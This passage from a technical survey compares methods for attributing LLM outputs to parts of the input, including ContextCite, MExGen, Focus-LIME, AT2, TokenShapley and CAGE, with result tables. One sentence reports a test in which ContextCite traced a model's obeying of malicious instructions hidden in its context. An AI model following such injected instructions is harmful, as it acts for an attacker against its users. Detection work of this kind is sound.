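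Unlike log-probabilities, logits also do not sum over response tokens. The two are nearly equal for an unlikely statement (at p = 0.01, the logit is −4.60 and the log-probability is −4.61) but far apart for a likely one (at p = 0.99, they are 4.60 and −0.01). For short, confident answers, the scores for two halves of a statement therefore need not add up to the scores for the whole.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues do test whether the scores add up in another sense. They delete random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the statement. This directly tests whether the sums predict the effect of removing several sentences at once, but it checks only the order, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the result.

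ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, attention weights and text similarity on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. Attention weights came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in the context, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time when the model obeyed it. This is easier than dividing a score fairly, because a single sentence causes the whole response.

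### From sentences to smaller units

MExGen scores sentences first, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words and repeats the calculation. It uses methods whose number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units. One is a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time and might make ten altered copies per unit, where the standard software makes thousands. Another, L-SHAP, estimates a unit's Shapley value by removing only its neighbours in the text.

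Neither method guarantees completeness. If two sentences interact but are far apart, L-SHAP removes each only while the other is present, so it credits each with the entire interaction, as leave-one-out does.

Refining one sentence can also change the scores of others. In the running example, the exact Shapley values for sentences A and B are 5 and 3. If a tool then splits A into its two tokens and scores the three units together, the tokens get 4 and 2, and B gets 2. A's parts now add up to 6 instead of 5, and B's score has dropped from 3 to 2, although neither B nor the model has changed. To avoid this, a tool could divide A's 5 between its tokens and keep B's score at 3, as the Owen value does.

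Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with SHAP's Partition Explainer by removing up to 20% of the tokens, highest attribution scores first, and measuring the drop in the output score. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. DistilBart and Flan-T5 are fairly small, with 306 million and 770 million parameters, while Flan-UL2 has 20 billion.

| Task and model | MExGen with LIME | MExGen with L-SHAP | MExGen with leave-one-out | Partition Explainer |
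|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

MExGen's advantage is large for DistilBart and small elsewhere. Leave-one-out on the same units does nearly as well in three of the five rows, so much of the benefit may come from the choice of units rather than the scoring method.

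*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the ICX360 library to apply MExGen to questions about a passage, and scores individual words only in the top-ranked sentence. This requires fewer model runs, but if an answer depends on facts in two sentences, the words in one of them get no scores.

### Dilution in long contexts

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution dilution" for spreading a limited number of runs over too many features. In its example, LIME has to estimate thousands of word scores for a 6,000-word contract from the outputs for 1,000 altered copies, so the scores for irrelevant words are mostly noise and the few words that matter are hard to pick out.

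Errors in the scores of irrelevant words accumulate in a long text, so the summed score of a long irrelevant paragraph can exceed that of a short decisive clause. Completeness does not cause this. It fixes the total of the scores, but irrelevant words should get 0 however many there are, so adding more of them should not reduce the scores of the relevant words.

Focus-LIME uses a smaller model to narrow the search. It applies LIME to the smaller model's output, first for paragraphs and then for sentences within the highest-scoring paragraphs. Then it runs the large model on copies of the full document, removing words only from the selected passages.

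Liu and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about contracts and scientific papers. They deleted between 1 and 100 of the highest-scoring words and averaged the drop in the probability of the original answer.

| Method | Contracts, GPT-4o | Contracts, DeepSeek V3 | Papers, GPT-4o | Papers, DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the smaller model only, 10,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
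| Focus-LIME | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

Random scores would also produce a drop of about 0, because 100 random words are less than 2% of a 6,000-word contract and will usually miss the relevant clause. But the shortage of runs may not fully explain the result, since 10,000 copies of the text didn't help either. LIME removes half the words from each copy on average, which may make the contract unreadable to any model. Focus-LIME keeps most of the document intact, so it reduces this problem too.

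Focus-LIME's selections also matched well with the passages that lawyers had marked as relevant in the contracts. When it selected twice as many words as the lawyers had, it covered 91% of the words they had marked.

The drawback of narrowing the search is that the tool treats everything outside the selected passages as permanently present. Suppose it selects sentence A in the running example and leaves sentence B in place. The function becomes 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2, and the Shapley values of A's two tokens are 5 and 3, compared with 4 and 2 in the full calculation. The scores still add up to 8, but B's share has moved to A, and the heatmap doesn't show that the answer also needed B.

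### Paying the cost in advance

ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move this cost to a training phase. Their method, AT2, starts from the attention weights that the model computes anyway. Some attention heads look at the relevant facts in the context and others at unrelated text, so averaging all the heads gives poor attributions for some models. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head:

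score of a sentence = Σ over heads (learned weight of the head) · (attention from the response to the sentence)

AT2 learns the weights by measuring the effect of 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples, which takes 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 responses, AT2 has used less computation, including training, than ContextCite would at 32 runs per response.

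AT2's score for an input sentence is exactly the sum of its tokens' scores, because the sentence's attention is the sum of its tokens' attention. AT2 can therefore learn from single tokens and then score sentences. But the scores have no fixed total, because training maximises the correlation between predicted and measured effects, and correlation does not depend on scale. In tests on summarisation and question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many runs, and clearly better than gradient norms or averaged attention. AT2's weights worked almost as well on new kinds of task as on the kind they were learned from.

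AT2 requires access to the model's attention weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, describes a method that needs only the text a model returns. The method trains one small network to tell genuine pairs of prompt and response from mismatched ones. This network assigns each pair a number called an energy, which is low for a good match. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that match a given response sentence well on their own and whose removal leaves a poor match.

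Training takes about 20,000 queries to the model, and scoring a response afterward takes none. The paper compares this with a sentence-level version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, which would reach the same total after 20 prompts. A method that needs only 32 queries per prompt would reach it after 625. The scores don't add up to any change in the output, because the network that produces them learns only which sentences to keep.

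The main test asks a model to write a short biography from a list of facts. The researchers check how well the model reproduces a target sentence when the prompt contains only the selected facts, and subtract how well it does when those facts are missing. They measure this in three ways: whether the new text logically implies the target sentence, how similar the two are in meaning, and how likely the model is to produce the target sentence word for word. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences are:

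| Selection method | Implication | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Sentence-level LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The surrogate comes close to LIME on implication, which the paper treats as its main measure. It is far behind on the other two measures, and the paper's explanation is that they give higher scores to facts that share words with the target. This is plausible, but a biography written from a list of facts mostly repeats them, so shared words are good evidence of where a sentence came from. The surrogate's advantage is that it needs little computation per prompt, not that it selects better facts.

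### TokenShapley

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, score every pair of a context token and a response token, and then add up the pairs on both sides. The score of a context sentence for a whole response is

Σ over tokens in the sentence Σ over tokens in the response (score of the pair)

This looks like the table at the start of the section, but the total is different. For each response token, TokenShapley finds the place in the context where the preceding words are most similar to the words before that token in the response. The lookup succeeds if the same token comes next in both places. The value function is 1 when the lookup succeeds with a given subset of the context and 0 when it fails, so it doesn't measure how the context changes the model's log-probabilities.

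With this choice, the time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows only in proportion to the length of the context. In the version that Xiao and colleagues tested, the scores for one response token add up to 1 if the lookup succeeds on the full context and to 0 if it fails. The total over the whole response is therefore the number of response tokens that the lookup would have predicted. If the model learned an answer in training and would have generated it without the context, a sentence that contains the same words can still get full credit.

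In these tests, TokenShapley was better at finding where the words of an answer appear than at finding what the model relied on. On a dataset in which people had marked the passage behind each key phrase in an answer, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time for Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. On questions about Wikipedia pages, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.417, about the same as ContextCite's 0.412 with 256 runs. But deleting the sentences it ranked highest from news articles lowered the log-probability of Llama 3's summary by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 runs.

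| Method | Unit of input | Runs of the explained model per response | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | sentence | 32 to 256 | no fixed total |
| MExGen | sentence, then phrase or word | proportional to the number of units | no fixed total |
| Focus-LIME | word in selected passages | set by the user | no fixed total |
| AT2 | token or sentence | less than one, after 64,000 in training | no fixed total |
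| Energy-based surrogate | sentence | none, after about 20,000 in training | no fixed total |
| TokenShapley | token | none | response tokens that the lookup predicts |

None of these methods divides the log-probability of the response among the parts of the input. That requires a complete method, such as direct Shapley scores for sentences or integrated gradients, and more computation.

### Credit that passes through earlier tokens

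When a method scores the prompt's effect on y2, it usually holds y1 fixed, so y2's column omits any influence the prompt had on y2 through y1. This omission doesn't matter when explaining a whole response, because y1 has its own column, but it does when explaining only the last sentence of an answer that the model worked out in several steps.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes a remedy called CAGE. CAGE uses any attribution method to score how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, including generated ones. It replaces negative scores with 0 and divides the rest by their sum, so that each generated token's shares add up to 1. Finally, it passes the shares assigned to generated tokens back to the prompt.

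Suppose y1 draws 0.9 from prompt token p1 and 0.1 from p2. The next token, y2, draws 0.2 from each of them and 0.6 from y1. CAGE divides this 0.6 in the proportions of y1's own shares:

- p1: 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.74
- p2: 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.26

Counting only direct influence gives both prompt tokens 0.2 and discards the other 0.6, so p1 and p2 look equally important. For longer responses, CAGE writes the shares as a matrix A and computes

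A + A² + A³ + ... = A · (I − A)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers influence that passes through one intermediate token, A³ covers two, and so on. The series ends because every step leads to an earlier token.

The results are shares, so they don't divide up the output score. In the table at the start of the section, the context raises the log-probability of y1 by 2 and that of y2 by 4.5, but CAGE gives each a total of 1. The paper criticises simple sums for treating all generated tokens as equally important, yet its normalisation gives every token it explains the same total. Removing negative scores also loses information. If three sentences score 3, −2 and 1, their shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, and the reader can't tell that the second sentence counted against the output.

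For methods that score tokens, CAGE first averages the scores within each pair of sentences, so the shares reflect credit per token rather than a sentence's total contribution. Methods that delete whole sentences don't need this step.

Multiplying shares also assumes that y2 depends on everything the prompt contributed to y1. Suppose one prompt sentence made y1 a number and another determined which number. If y2 depends only on y1 being a number, all the credit that passes through y1 should go to the first of these sentences, but CAGE divides it between the two. The paper presents CAGE as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not a description of the network's internal computation.

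### How well CAGE works

One test uses school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the real ones. It measures attribution coverage, the proportion of real sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table compares direct influence only (left of each arrow) with CAGE (right) for two of the five underlying methods.

| Underlying method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
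|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting sentences | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |

CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40%. Most of the gain comes from the methods that alter the text, while results for the gradient-based methods often hardly change. The measure also treats all the real sentences as equally important, so a sentence that gets too much credit counts as missed. A method that spreads credit more evenly will therefore score better, even if the model didn't use the sentences evenly.

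The deletion tests avoid this weakness. The researchers removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the output fell. CAGE beat direct influence in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets, four models, five underlying methods and two versions of the measure. The average improvement was between 11% and 16%, depending on the set of comparisons, though some differences were as small as 0.001. This is good evidence that the indirect routes carry information about which sentences matter.

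The paper also tests CAGE with parts removed, and concludes that dropping the normalisation consistently makes the results worse. This holds for scores from deleting sentences. On Qwen 3 8B, the result rose from 0.186 to 0.212 without normalisation, and to 0.214 when negative scores were also allowed (lower is better). Direct influence alone scored about 0.24. But for scores that combine attention with integrated gradients, normalisation made almost no difference, as the three versions of CAGE scored 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354. Each figure comes from only 100 examples.

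Normalising scores from deletion keeps long routes from overwhelming everything else. Without it, a route with three steps, each with a raw score of 5, gets 5 · 5 · 5 = 125. A tool could restore the units afterwards by multiplying y2's shares by 4.5, which would give p1 3.33 and p2 1.17, but these scores would add up to the right total only because the tool had rescaled them.

### Sentences in a reasoning trace

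Indirect influence is a bigger problem with reasoning models, because they generate most of the text between the question and the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used AT2 to attribute the final answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to sentences in its reasoning. On reading-comprehension questions and questions about global opinions, AT2 again did about as well as regression fitted to many model runs for each answer.

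Their tests hide some sentences of the trace from the model and leave the rest as it was. This can make an essential step look unimportant. Suppose a trace contains these sentences:

1. Three boxes of four pens make 12 pens.
2. So there are 12 pens at the start.
3. After giving away 5, there are 7 left.

Removing the first sentence probably has little effect on the answer "7", because the other two sentences already contain its result. But if the model had made a mistake in the first sentence, it would probably have carried through to the answer. To measure this effect, one has to remove the sentence, let the model regenerate everything after it many times, and compare the answers.

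Complete scores have a related problem. The last sentence of a trace often contains the answer, and a model can generate "7" from "there are 7 left" with little other context. A complete method may then correctly attribute nearly all of the rise in log-probability to that sentence, which doesn't help a user who wants to know which earlier steps led to the 7.

CAGE is better suited to this question because it can follow the 7 back through the trace to the prompt. It needs a score for every pair of sentences. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' collection has 144 sentences, which makes 10,296 pairs within the trace alone. A single run with one sentence removed and the rest of the trace fixed gives the log-probabilities of all the later sentences, so 144 runs cover all the pairs. But these are still leave-one-out scores on a fixed trace, so a step that the model later repeats can get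 too little credit in the pairwise scores that CAGE starts from.
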